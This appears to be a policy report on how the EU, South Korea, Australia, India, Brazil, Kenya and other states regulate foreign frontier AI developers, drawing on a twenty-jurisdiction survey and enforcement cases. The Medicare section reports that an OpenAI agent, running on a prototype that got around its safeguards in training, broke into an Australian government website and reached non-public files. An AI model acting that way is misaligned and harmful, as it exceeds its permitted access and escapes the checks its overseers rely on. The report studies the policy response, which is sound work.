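A company that expects the EU to reverse a decision has less reason to prepare for it. Suppose that preparing early for a new duty costs a developer $50 million, while rushing at the end costs $70 million. Waiting is cheaper on average if the developer sees more than a 29 percent chance that the EU will drop the duty altogether. The Commission gave companies grounds to raise their estimate of that chance when it proposed a pause four months after ruling one out.

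Frontier developers, though, have more reason to expect the EU to keep its deadlines. The duties for models began on schedule in August 2025, although the chief executives had asked for a pause, and the Commission sent its first formal requests within weeks of gaining its enforcement powers. The deferrals therefore probably hurt the EU's credibility most among the makers and users of high-risk systems, to whom the deferred duties apply.

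No other legislature has yet clearly slowed or changed a bill because of the omnibus. Colorado postponed its law on high-risk AI in August 2025, three months before the Commission's proposal. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026 as planned, with a grace period of at least a year for fines. Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025, three weeks after the Commission proposed the European delay. Opponents of such laws can now cite the EU's delay when they ask for more time, but few countries had copied the AI Act, so few had a matching timetable to postpone.

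## What have other non-producing states put into law?

Outside the EU, non-producing states have published a great deal on general-purpose AI, but very little of it binds the companies that build the models. Schwab and colleagues documented this in an August 2026 survey of twenty jurisdictions. South Korea is the main exception. Australia also plans to introduce binding rules, because an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government websites in June.

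### The survey of twenty jurisdictions

The survey covers 20 jurisdictions: the EU, France, Germany, Switzerland and the UK in Europe; Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India and Australia in Asia and the Pacific; Canada, Brazil, Peru and Chile in the Americas; and Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, decrees, official guidance, strategies and bills. They kept 101 documents that either define general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or respond to risks specific to it, and recorded every section that fell within at least one of four areas.

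| Area | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A duty to assess dangers to a whole sector or to society | 16 jurisdictions have one, but under a quarter of the provisions send the result to a named authority |
| Evaluation | A duty to test or check something specific | 136 provisions, six of them binding |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | A ban or limit, or a duty to watch for serious incidents | 183 provisions, 127 of which forbid something |
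| Incident reporting | A duty to notify someone after serious harm | 27 provisions, three of which set both a deadline and a consequence |

Of the 382 provisions found, 85, or 22 percent, are binding law in force. The EU has 26 of these, Brazil 18, the UK 12 and South Korea eight. Ten jurisdictions have none, including France and Germany, where EU law applies anyway. The ten also seem to include the UAE, whose only two binding provisions come from a financial free zone in Dubai.

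Many of the binding provisions don't concern the makers of models. For example, all twelve of the UK's provisions are in two statutes on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. In the sample, only EU law requires providers to report serious AI incidents.

Most of the prohibitions also concern conduct. Ninety of the 127 forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid an ability and 13 forbid a result. Only one deals with help in making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and none deals with the ability to hack. None of them specifies how capable a model must be before the ban applies.

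The researchers also recorded 205 absences, each only after they had checked every type of official source and an outside expert had reviewed their findings and found nothing further. An absence in the survey is therefore much better evidence than a blank in an ordinary list of AI laws, although a researcher with more time or better Korean or Arabic might still find something. South Africa is recorded as absent in all four areas because its government withdrew a draft AI policy in April 2026.

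The survey leaves out companies' voluntary commitments, court rulings, and everything on defence and national security, where governments often don't publish their rules. It also omits general AI laws that contain nothing specific to general-purpose models, such as the Council of Europe's AI convention, the only binding international treaty on AI. Its count of reporting duties covers only those that begin once serious harm has occurred, so it would not include a duty to report a near miss.

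### From legal texts to companies' behaviour

The counts are a more reliable measure of how much text governments have written than of how strict it is. Each relevant section of a document normally counts once, whether it compels every developer to submit its models for testing or calls for an office to fill in a form. Australia has 25 provisions on evaluation, but 13 of them come from New South Wales, whose assessment framework binds the state's own agencies. The researchers also based their four areas partly on the EU's AI Act, so the EU was bound to score well.

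A bigger limitation is that a legal text doesn't show whether anyone obeys it. Japan has 25 provisions and no binding law, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". When the government wanted to keep certain telecommunications suppliers out on security grounds, it issued guidance that named nobody, and everyone knew which supplier it meant.

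Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI requires officials to check a system before release and again after any major update to the model. A supplier that ignores the guideline breaks no law but may lose a government contract.

This is one expert's account, and it applies more to firms that depend on Japanese ministries than to a developer in California. OpenAI might accept the checks to win a government contract and still ignore a ministry's advice on how to train its next model. Similar accounts from the UAE and Chile, where chatbots on shopping sites began identifying themselves after a consumer agency only recommended it, also concern companies doing business locally. The survey is a good guide to what a government could enforce in court, but finding out how developers behave would require asking them and their regulators.

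### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea is the only jurisdiction in the sample besides the EU whose law imposes binding duties on providers of general-purpose models. Its AI Basic Act became law in January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea.

The act's strictest duties concern "high-performance" AI. A company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of such a system, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. An accompanying decree sets three conditions, all of which the system must meet:

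- Its training used at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It uses state-of-the-art technology.
- It could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

The Korean government set a threshold ten times higher than the EU's and gave companies two more grounds for arguing that the duties don't apply. Its rules also don't mention loss of control over AI or help with making weapons of mass destruction. The EU's Code of Practice covers both in detail.

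A foreign company with no address or office in Korea must name a local representative if its revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million), its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won (about $7 million), or it averaged at least a million daily users in Korea over the last three months of that year. The representative submits the safety results to the ministry, and the law treats the representative's violations as the company's own. The EU's rule on representatives has no size test.

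The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000. The developer in the earlier example, with revenue of $68 billion a year, earns that in about ten seconds, and its maximum fine in the EU would be 100,000 times larger. The Korean fine covers three offences: failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to name a representative, and disobeying a ministry order to stop or correct a violation. A developer that never assesses its model's risks therefore faces no fine unless the ministry investigates and orders it to comply, and the developer refuses.

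The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year for fines and said it would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations. The law's first year is therefore a poor test of whether Korea can make a foreign developer comply.

Schwab and colleagues found two gaps in the Korean rules. Article 30 covers testing, but it only requires companies to make an effort to have "high-impact" AI, such as systems for hiring or medical care, certified in advance. This is probably why the survey lists the article as binding but concludes that no jurisdiction outside the EU makes developers evaluate their models. The act also creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. In summer 2026 the government was consulting on a notice for companies above the threshold that could partly fill this second gap.

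### One model under two laws

Suppose an American company trains a closed model that uses 400 billion parameters for each token on about 21 trillion tokens. Training takes about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The company offers the model in Europe and Korea.

| | EU | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Compute compared with the threshold | Five times as much | Half as much |
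| Legal result | The EU presumes systemic risk, but the company can argue against it | The model is not high-performance AI |
| Assess and reduce the model's systemic risks | Yes | No |
| Test it adversarially | Yes | No |
| Report serious incidents to an AI authority | Yes | No |
| Tell users they are dealing with AI | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine for breaking these rules | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | 30 million won |

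In Korea, the model stays outside the class no matter how dangerous it proves to be, because it fails the first of the three conditions. If the company doubled the computation, the model would meet that condition, but the company could still dispute the other two.

A high threshold spares Korean companies such as SK Telecom, whose A.X K1 is far below both thresholds, and would leave the ministry only a handful of models to supervise. Korea may also lose little by exempting a model like the one in the example, since its developer must test it for Europe anyway. A Korean official could ask to see those tests but could not demand them under the duties for high-performance AI. But for now the strictest duties would fall almost entirely on foreign companies, which gives American negotiators an argument under the trade promises Korea made in 2025.

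### Testing institutes that depend on consent

The UK, Japan and Canada have concentrated on testing models. Britain's AI Security Institute measures dangerous abilities, tries to break through safeguards and studies "human uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. In the sample, only the institute and the EU's Code of Practice are sources of rules on human-uplift tests. But the institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit, so Anthropic broke no law when it released Mythos 5.1 without British testing.

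Canada is expanding its institute, now called the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute. The country also has a voluntary code of conduct, but a Canadian expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed said it has little influence because the main frontier developers have not signed it. The expert did not expect a general AI law, because the government's priority is to help companies sell AI.

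Eleven jurisdictions in the sample have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Most governments set up their institutes to do research and give advice, and put off deciding what to require of developers. That was faster than passing a law, and it avoided conflict with companies whose models they wanted to examine.

Enforcement powers mostly belong to older bodies. Of the 144 public bodies the survey identifies, about four in five existed before they dealt with AI. A banking supervisor can fine a bank under a decades-old law, but it has few people who can test a frontier model. The new institutes have people who can do this, but they lack comparable legal powers. Of 31 bodies created specifically for AI, only four have enforcement powers on paper: the AI Office, two bodies in the UAE, and a Kenyan commissioner so far only proposed in a bill.

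Even an institute with enforcement powers would often have nothing to enforce, because most of the rules on testing specify a type of test but no pass mark. If a model completes a simulated cyberattack in three of ten attempts, no rule outside the EU determines whether the developer must fix it, and the EU leaves much of that judgment to the developer.

Giving an institute the power to punish could also make developers less willing to cooperate. Companies now let British testers see models before release partly because the testers can't use the results against them. A government could try to avoid this problem by limiting the institute to testing and letting a separate regulator act on its findings, but developers would soon realise that the regulator was getting the results. Their goodwill would matter less if the law made testing compulsory.

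### Singapore's methods and Switzerland's reliance on the EU

Singapore has issued non-binding guidance on testing AI and reporting incidents. Its AI Verify toolkit names specific attacks to try on a system, and a 2026 starter kit explains how to test applications built on language models. A hospital with no AI researchers could use these to check a chatbot before patients see it, without the developer's permission, but could not use them to examine how the developer trained the model. Singapore's framework for generative AI also recommends reporting incidents above a severity threshold, which it doesn't define. The government has said it will test frontier models itself.

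Switzerland has done much less, with a single document in the survey and no binding law on general-purpose models. An expert reviewer attributed this to reliance on the EU's AI Act. That reliance makes some sense for a small country surrounded by EU members. Many Swiss companies have to follow the act to sell in the EU, and an American developer that improves its security for Europe also protects the Swiss.

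But the Swiss government has no vote on the act and no right under it to see a developer's reports. It cannot make the AI Office investigate a model that harms people in Zurich. If a developer limits a safeguard to EU accounts, Swiss users may not get it. When the EU postpones a duty, Switzerland has no rule of its own to apply instead.

### Supervision through banks and other licensed firms

A government can also regulate AI through companies it already licenses. About a quarter of the documents in the survey apply to a single sector, most often finance. All five financial documents are guidance or recommendations, yet 15 of their 21 provisions come from a body with power to enforce them. The UAE's central bank, for example, advises licensed institutions to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year, and a bank that ignores this advice risks losing its licence.

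Regulating through financial supervisors is quick because it needs no new legislation and banks are used to answering their supervisor's questions. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, for example, has extended an existing reporting duty to cover AI, telling institutions to file a report if a customer's use of deepfakes or generative AI makes them suspicious.

A supervisor has power only over the firms it licenses. Of 97 provisions in sector-specific documents, 25 apply to providers, and only four, none of them enforceable, call for an evaluation of the general-purpose model itself. Old reporting duties also cover only the kinds of events they were written for. If a model starts behaving deceptively but causes no data breach, service failure or suspicious payment, a bank may have nothing it must report. South Korea's financial guidelines, though voluntary, are better on this point because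 they recommend that firms report AI incidents that might grow into a risk to the whole system, even before any harm occurs.

### The Medicare breach

Australia had 45 provisions in the survey, more than any other jurisdiction outside the EU, but few were binding. In April 2026, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* set out a policy of relying on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute.

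Two months later, an OpenAI agent broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. The agent ran on a prototype that got around its safeguards during training, according to CNA's *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

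The government ordered a review by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that OpenAI had cooperated well since September but that the timing and method of its first disclosure were inadequate. The government's own procedures were designed for deliberate attacks, so officials were slow to see that a company's own test could raise wider questions. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra.

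Australia had no binding duty on developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models within a fixed time. The only provision in the survey for providers in Australia to report AI incidents is non-binding guidance. A typical data-breach law would not have filled the gap, because it requires the organisation holding the data to report, and that organisation can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

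Other countries' laws might not have helped much either. South Korea's act has no channel for such reports. Britain's institute cannot test a prototype that a company keeps to itself. OpenAI could have argued that the EU's duties don't cover a model still in training, or that an intrusion with minor effects isn't a serious incident. PM&C recommends that the government consider compulsory reporting of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", a broader trigger that would cover near misses as well as disasters.

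In September the Australian government was already considering laws from 2027 that might require companies to report breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). On 10 November Albanese went further with a planned law that would set standards for every frontier AI company operating in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls in place during development and deployment, and notify the government quickly of incidents. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that they would have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety and security plans.

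The AI Safety Institute would test the models, and a new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that refuse testing or fail to report. The institute's findings would then have legal force, unlike those of the institutes in Britain, Japan and Canada.

The government is also considering a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if an AI model it had developed did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Hacking laws generally require intent to break in, and perhaps nobody at OpenAI meant the agent to enter the Medicare site. Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law.

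The plan depends on the company doing business in Australia. OpenAI does, so the law could cover a prototype that no Australian has used. A developer with no Australian customers, staff or money could ignore it, even if its agent broke into the same website. OpenAI is unlikely to leave over a duty to report incidents, since it already has similar duties in Europe. A country of 28 million people would find it harder to impose rules that forced OpenAI to change how it trains its models.

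PM&C recommends increasing Australia's leverage by encouraging frontier companies to do research, training and safety work there. The regulator would then have offices to inspect and people to question, although the companies could threaten to move that work elsewhere if the rules became too strict. Australia also needs staff who can assess a frontier model. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan provided for such staff and how anyone would know they were competent.

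## What can a middle-income state do about a foreign developer?

Australia's planned law relies on OpenAI wanting to keep 28 million fairly wealthy potential customers. India has about fifty times as many people, and Sam Altman said in February 2026 that 100 million of them used ChatGPT every week. Only the United States had more users. But most Indian users pay nothing, which limits the Indian government's leverage over OpenAI.

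### Many users, little revenue

India probably provides a small part of OpenAI's revenue. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a cheaper Indian subscription at 399 rupees (less than $5) a month, a fifth of the price of its standard plan, and that November it began offering the subscription free for a year. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that in the 90 days before the August launch, Indians downloaded the ChatGPT app 29 million times and spent $3.6 million in it. At that rate, the app would earn about $15 million a year in India, roughly 0.1 percent of the $13 billion OpenAI reportedly took in during 2025. The estimate leaves out Indian companies that pay OpenAI directly, but even if they paid ten times as much, India's share would be a little over 1 percent.

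Meta's last regional figures, for the final quarter of 2023, show a similar gap. The company earned $68.44 per Facebook user in the United States and Canada, $23.14 in Europe, and $4.50 in a group of regions that includes Latin America and Africa.

If a developer stays in a country only when its revenue there exceeds the cost of complying, a country that brings in as little revenue as India can impose only demands that cost little to meet. But current revenue understates India's leverage, because OpenAI would be unlikely to give away subscriptions there unless it expected to earn money from those users later.

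Regulators in these countries are often small or new. The Indian government set up a four-member Data Protection Board in November 2025. Brazil's data-protection authority, the ANPD, has more experience, but its fines cannot exceed 50 million reais (about $10 million) per violation.

Many of these countries also run their services on foreign computers. The Brazilian government estimates that about 60 percent of the country's digital workload runs abroad. In July 2025 new European sanctions disrupted a large Indian company when Microsoft responded to them by cutting off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Nayara sued in Delhi and got its services back within about a week.

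Governments that want foreign investment have another reason to avoid a dispute with a foreign developer. In late 2025 Google, Microsoft and Amazon promised to invest about $67 billion in India over several years, more than fifty times the budget of the Indian government's AI programme.

Middle-income states may be most exposed through trade. Vietnam's exports to the United States in 2024 were worth more than a quarter of its yearly output, so a tariff would hurt it far more than any AI company could. In a July 2025 deal, Indonesia got a threatened American tariff reduced from 32 to 19 percent and promised companies certainty that they could move personal data to the United States.

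### Where the laws and bills stand

| Law or bill | Position in early December 2026 | Does it reach a foreign developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil's bill 2338/2023 | Through the Senate, waiting in the Chamber of Deputies | Yes, if it passes |
| Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill | A Senate committee recommends dropping it | In its wording, but with little means of enforcement |
| Nigeria's digital economy bill | In committee at the end of July | Yes, if it passes |
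| Vietnam's AI law | In force since 1 March 2026 | Yes, mainly for high-risk systems |
| India's AI Governance Guidelines | Published in November 2025, not binding | No |
| India's 2026 intermediary rules | In force since 20 February 2026 | Only if it also runs a platform |

Brazil's Senate passed its AI bill unanimously in December 2024. Two weeks earlier, the senator responsible for the text had removed protections for workers at the request of the national industry confederation, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *The artificial intelligence legislation in Brazil*. The Chamber planned to vote on 27 May 2026 but did not. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the delay to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive clauses and the election calendar. In June the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that progress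 depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By July the Chamber had postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026).

On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The Chamber does not appear to have voted since. If it changes the bill significantly, the Senate must vote again, as Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act* explains.

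The bill would require providers to report serious incidents, but Schwab and colleagues note that it lets a sectoral authority set the deadline. A companion bill from the government would make Brazil's ANPD the regulator for AI that no other agency covers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the national system for the development regulation and governance*, the ANPD could issue binding rules on incident reporting. It could also ask what data developers used to train high-risk AI, but only for AI in the public sector, so it would learn more about a benefits-screening tool than about ChatGPT.

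While the bill waits, Brazil regulates AI through professions and industries. Since August, the national medical council's rules have left final decisions on diagnosis and treatment to doctors and barred AI systems from giving patients a diagnosis directly. Those rules bind doctors and hospitals. The Chamber has moved faster on a digital markets bill, which would give Brazil's competition authority more power over large platforms (Vilanova, 2026, *Votação do PL das big techs deverá ficar para a próxima semana*). The Chamber has approved that bill (Câmara dos Deputados, *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*).

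Kenya's bill defines a provider as a person who develops an AI system, according to Oraro's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, so its wording covers OpenAI. Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) lists the duties of providers and deployers of high-risk AI, who would have to assess risks and effects on human rights before deployment, keep records of their datasets, and make the system's decisions explainable. A new AI Commissioner could inspect premises and demand information. The duties do not include appointing a representative in Kenya, so a foreign developer might have no premises there for the Commissioner to inspect and nobody to summon.

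The bill's prospects are poor. In October a Senate committee rejected it for fear that its penalties and compliance rules would stifle local innovation (Ngugi 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). By 4 December the committee had recommended that the Senate wait for a national policy before legislating, according to Whitehead (2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*).

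Nigeria's bill would require providers to assess the risks of their systems and a regulator to accredit the auditors who check them. Indonesia has instead drafted a presidential regulation, which officials submitted for approval in June 2026, according to *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation (July 2026 update)* (Sun, 2026).

Vietnam has gone further than the others, since its law is already in force and covers foreign organisations that take part in AI activities there. A foreign provider of a high-risk system must have a contact point in Vietnam. If the system needs certification before use, the provider must also have a commercial presence or an authorised representative in the country. Most systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, and those in health, education and finance have until September 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how foreign companies will respond.

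India has chosen not to write a general AI law for now. Its guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents, and Schwab and colleagues note that the government attached no penalties in order to encourage companies to report more openly. India's binding rules apply to intermediaries, such as social media companies. They must label synthetic images, video and audio, and usually have three hours to remove unlawful material after an official order. A company that fails to act can lose its protection against liability for what users post. The rules cover X because it runs a platform as well as a chatbot, but they probably don't cover a developer that only sells access to a model.

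The Indian government once tried to control the release of AI models. Google's Gemini gave an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi that angered officials, and on 1 March 2024 the IT ministry told platforms to get its permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indians. Start-up founders and investors objected. Two weeks later the ministry replaced the notice with one that asked for labels and warnings but did not require permission.

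### X and Meta in Brazil

Most of the successful enforcement has used older laws. Sun finds that the most prominent interventions against AI companies have relied on data-protection law that predates current AI. The best-known Brazilian case shows what a determined court can do to a foreign technology company, although it didn't concern AI.

In 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, ordered X to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. Elon Musk, X's owner, refused and called the orders censorship. On 17 August X closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened its legal representative with arrest. Moraes gave the company 24 hours to name a new representative, and on 30 August he suspended X throughout the country, where it had more than 20 million users.

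Moraes also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet service owned by SpaceX, another of Musk's companies. He reasoned that X and Starlink formed one economic group. On 13 September the court had 18.35 million reais (about $3.3 million) transferred from the two companies to the Brazilian treasury, more than half of it from Starlink. X then appointed a representative, blocked the user accounts at issue and paid its remaining fines, and the court lifted the ban on 8 October, after 39 days.

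Taking one company's money to pay another's fines was legally contentious. It would be easier to defend today because Musk has since combined SpaceX, X and the developer of Grok. If Brazil fined that developer, it could collect the money from Starlink's Brazilian income.

In July 2025 President Trump announced a 50 percent tariff on many Brazilian goods, citing the trial of former president Jair Bolsonaro and Brazilian court orders against American social media companies. The US Treasury also imposed sanctions on Justice Alexandre de Moraes. Brazil did not reverse the orders. The United States lifted the sanctions in December 2025, and the US Supreme Court struck down the legal basis for the tariff in February 2026. Brazil has a large domestic market and sends only about 12 percent of its exports to the United States, so Vietnam or Kenya would find it harder to resist similar pressure.

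The ANPD's order to Meta concerned AI training directly. In June 2024 Meta had changed its privacy policy so that it could train models on Brazilians' public posts. On 2 July the ANPD told it to stop or pay 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day, because Meta had given users too little information and made it too complicated to object. The ANPD was also worried about children's data. Human Rights Watch had recently found photographs of Brazilian children in a public dataset that developers used for training.

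Meta called the decision a setback for innovation and switched off its generative AI features in Brazil, then negotiated. On 30 August, after 59 days, the ANPD let training resume under a compliance plan. Meta had to notify users by email and in its apps, provide a simpler objection form that people without accounts could also use, and exclude the data of anyone under 18. It launched its AI assistant in Brazil that October. The daily fine was trivial for a company of Meta's size, so the delay to its products and the risk of further orders probably mattered more.

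### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In January 2026 people used Grok to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images. Indonesia blocked the chatbot on 10 January, Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines within a week. X had already restricted some image functions to paying customers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse them but did not stop the misuse.

On 14 January X announced that the Grok account on its platform would no longer let any user edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The company also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal. Malaysia restored access on 23 January. Indonesia did so on 1 February, after X described its safeguards in a letter, but the government said it could block the service again.

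The blocks lasted 12 and 22 days. The change cannot be attributed to Indonesia and Malaysia alone, because regulators in Britain, California and the EU were acting at the same time. India had given X 72 hours to respond to a notice, and X removed about 3,500 posts and more than 600 accounts. Brazilian officials issued recommendations instead of a block. In February they concluded that X's corrective measures were insufficient, according to Sun.

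Sun also reports that Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, found that its powers over social media did not cover xAI's separate chatbot. Indonesia could therefore stop the service before Britain, a much richer country, had settled which law applied. But a government that can block a chatbot in a day can also do so to silence criticism.

### ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Clearview in Europe

European cases help separate the effect of a state's wealth from the effect of what it demands. In 2023, an order from Italy's data protection authority led OpenAI to add new notices and controls within about four weeks, although the company had no Italian office. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. According to Sun, a court annulled the fine in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. The threat to the service therefore achieved far more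 than three years of proceedings.

DeepSeek had denied the Italian data-protection authority's jurisdiction, but it cooperated with Italy's competition and consumer authority, which wanted clearer warnings that the chatbot's answers might be false. DeepSeek made binding commitments, and the authority closed the case in January 2026. Adding a warning is much easier for a developer than changing how it handles personal data.

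Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells a search tool to police. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had ignored its order, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in September 2024. Clearview says EU law does not apply to it, and it appears to have paid none of the roughly €96 million.

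The legal argument alone can take years, as Britain's £7.5 million fine against Clearview shows. A tribunal cancelled the fine in October 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign law-enforcement bodies. In October 2025, a higher tribunal ruled that the British regulator did have jurisdiction and sent the case back. By then, more than three years after the fine, the regulator had collected none of the money. In the United States, its home country, Clearview could not escape the courts, and it settled an Illinois lawsuit in 2022 by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies in the country.

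### Why some orders worked

| Case | Money or staff in the country | Could the state block the service? | Main demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X in Brazil | Yes, including Starlink's accounts | Yes | Block accounts and name a representative | X complied |
| Meta in Brazil | Yes | Yes, but it did not try | Inform users and let them object | Meta complied |
| Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia | Little | Yes | Stop sexualised images of real people | X added restrictions |
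| ChatGPT in Italy | None in 2023 | Yes | Add notices, an age check and a right to object | OpenAI complied |
| DeepSeek in Italy, data protection | None known | The app, but not the weights | Stop processing Italians' data | DeepSeek denied jurisdiction |
| Clearview in Europe | None | It had no public service to block | Delete data and pay fines | Clearview refused |

Local assets helped Brazil enforce its orders, but the ChatGPT case shows that a state can succeed without them if the company wants to keep its users there. The power to block a service gives a state little leverage over a company that does not mind losing those users, as DeepSeek's first reply suggests. Clearview had no users to lose in Europe and no assets there that a court could seize.

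Narrow demands were also easier for companies to accept. X could appoint a lawyer and Meta could rewrite a form without changing their businesses elsewhere. Obeying an order to delete every European face from its database would have damaged Clearview's main product, and the company might not have known which faces were European.

The importance of public support is harder to assess. Few people would defend sexualised images of children, so officials in Indonesia and Malaysia faced little opposition. But a September 2024 AtlasIntel poll found Brazilians almost evenly split over the suspension of X, and the court won anyway. Judges with secure positions may need public approval less than ministers facing election do.

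These cases are a poor sample for estimating how often orders succeed. They became famous because a government acted openly and a large company resisted. Foreign newspapers are unlikely to notice when a company quietly obeys or ignores a letter from a regulator in Nairobi.

### Did any order change how a model was trained?

Only the Meta case clearly affected training. For about two months Meta could not train on Brazilians' posts, and afterwards it had to exclude minors and people who objected. These restrictions didn't require Meta to test a model for dangerous abilities, and one country's missing posts probably had little effect on what its models could do.

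The Grok restrictions changed what people could do with the model. X may also have adjusted the model, but it could have implemented the measures it described with filters and location checks. The Italian orders gave ChatGPT users more control over their data. In July 2025, a Turkish court ordered specific Grok outputs blocked, which again left the model unchanged.

A practical reason for this pattern is that a small regulator does better to demand things it can check with an ordinary user account. An official in Jakarta can upload a photograph and see whether Grok still undresses the person in it. But to learn whether a developer removed something from its training data, the official would need records from another continent and someone who could interpret them.

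### Do ambitious bills lead the way?

On a favourable reading, Kenya and Nigeria are setting terms before foreign products become too embedded to control. A law also gives officials the right to ask questions, and neighbouring states can copy it.

The Kenyan bill also covers problems that European law treats lightly. Providers would have to assess how many jobs might disappear if AI affected employment, and run retraining programmes with the government. Because Kenya has many young workers in outsourcing, including people who label data for AI companies, this is a reasonable priority. Vellum's *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* reports that some policy specialists considered the bill premature and too influenced by the EU's approach.

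The penalties in the Kenyan bill support the sceptics. The maximum fine is 5 million shillings, or about $39,000. The developer in the earlier example, with revenue of $68 billion a year, earns that in 18 seconds, but the fine might force a start-up in Nairobi to close. The bill also provides for up to two years in prison and makes directors liable if they knew of an offence and failed to exercise due diligence. However, Kenya can easily arrest only directors who are in the country. The bill would therefore threaten local companies most, which is close to what worried the Senate committee. Analysts quoted in Mwanaspoti's *Why gaps in AI Bill could expose Kenya to data exploitation risks* add that the bill leaves gaps on liability and on control over Kenyan data.

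A fine based on local revenue would spread the burden more fairly. At 2 percent, a foreign company earning $100 million in a country would risk a $2 million fine, while a start-up earning $100,000 would risk $2,000. The state would still need a way to collect the money, such as a right to take it from local customers' payments to the company.

Lower-middle-income states already have some power over foreign developers. In July 2024 Nigeria's consumer-protection commission fined Meta $220 million over its handling of WhatsApp users' data. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025, and Meta warned that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country. Meta stayed, and that October it settled a separate case with Nigeria's data-protection authority. The commission had used existing law, and its leverage came from Meta's tens of millions of Nigerian users.

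The sceptics have the better case so far about duties on how foreign developers build models. The bills are more promising as rules for the hospitals, employers and public agencies that use AI. A legislature that also wants some influence over developers could require a local representative, base fines on local revenue, and accept test reports that developers have already written for the EU.

### Who gets to write the international rules

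If national rules have limited reach, these states have a strong interest in international ones. Yet a 2024 report by a United Nations advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had taken part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives. Only seven countries had taken part in all of them.

The Council of Europe's AI convention shows how this happens. Schwab and colleagues report that eleven states from outside the organisation helped negotiate it, five of them Latin American and the rest high-income. No African or Southeast Asian state took part, nor did India. Cameroon and Ghana became observers in 2025, after the text was final. They could join the treaty, but it was too late to ask for it to include help with testing or protection against a sudden loss of access. Schwab and colleagues cite Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji, who regard national and regional strategies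 as the most practical way for such countries to gain influence.

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, is more optimistic about states with technical ability and ties to both the United States and China, such as South Korea, Singapore and India. Nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, so governments rely on audits and certificates, and the two countries have little reason to trust each other's. A third country with credible institutions could certify systems for both. It could also delay choosing a side, or adopt some rules from each.

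This strategy suits India better than Kenya. It requires an institution that can test frontier models and that both sides trust, and India does not yet have one. Both sides must also want an intermediary. Trump and Xi rejected AI regulation when they met in late September 2026, according to Senado Notícias, so there was no agreement for India to certify.

### The cost of losing access

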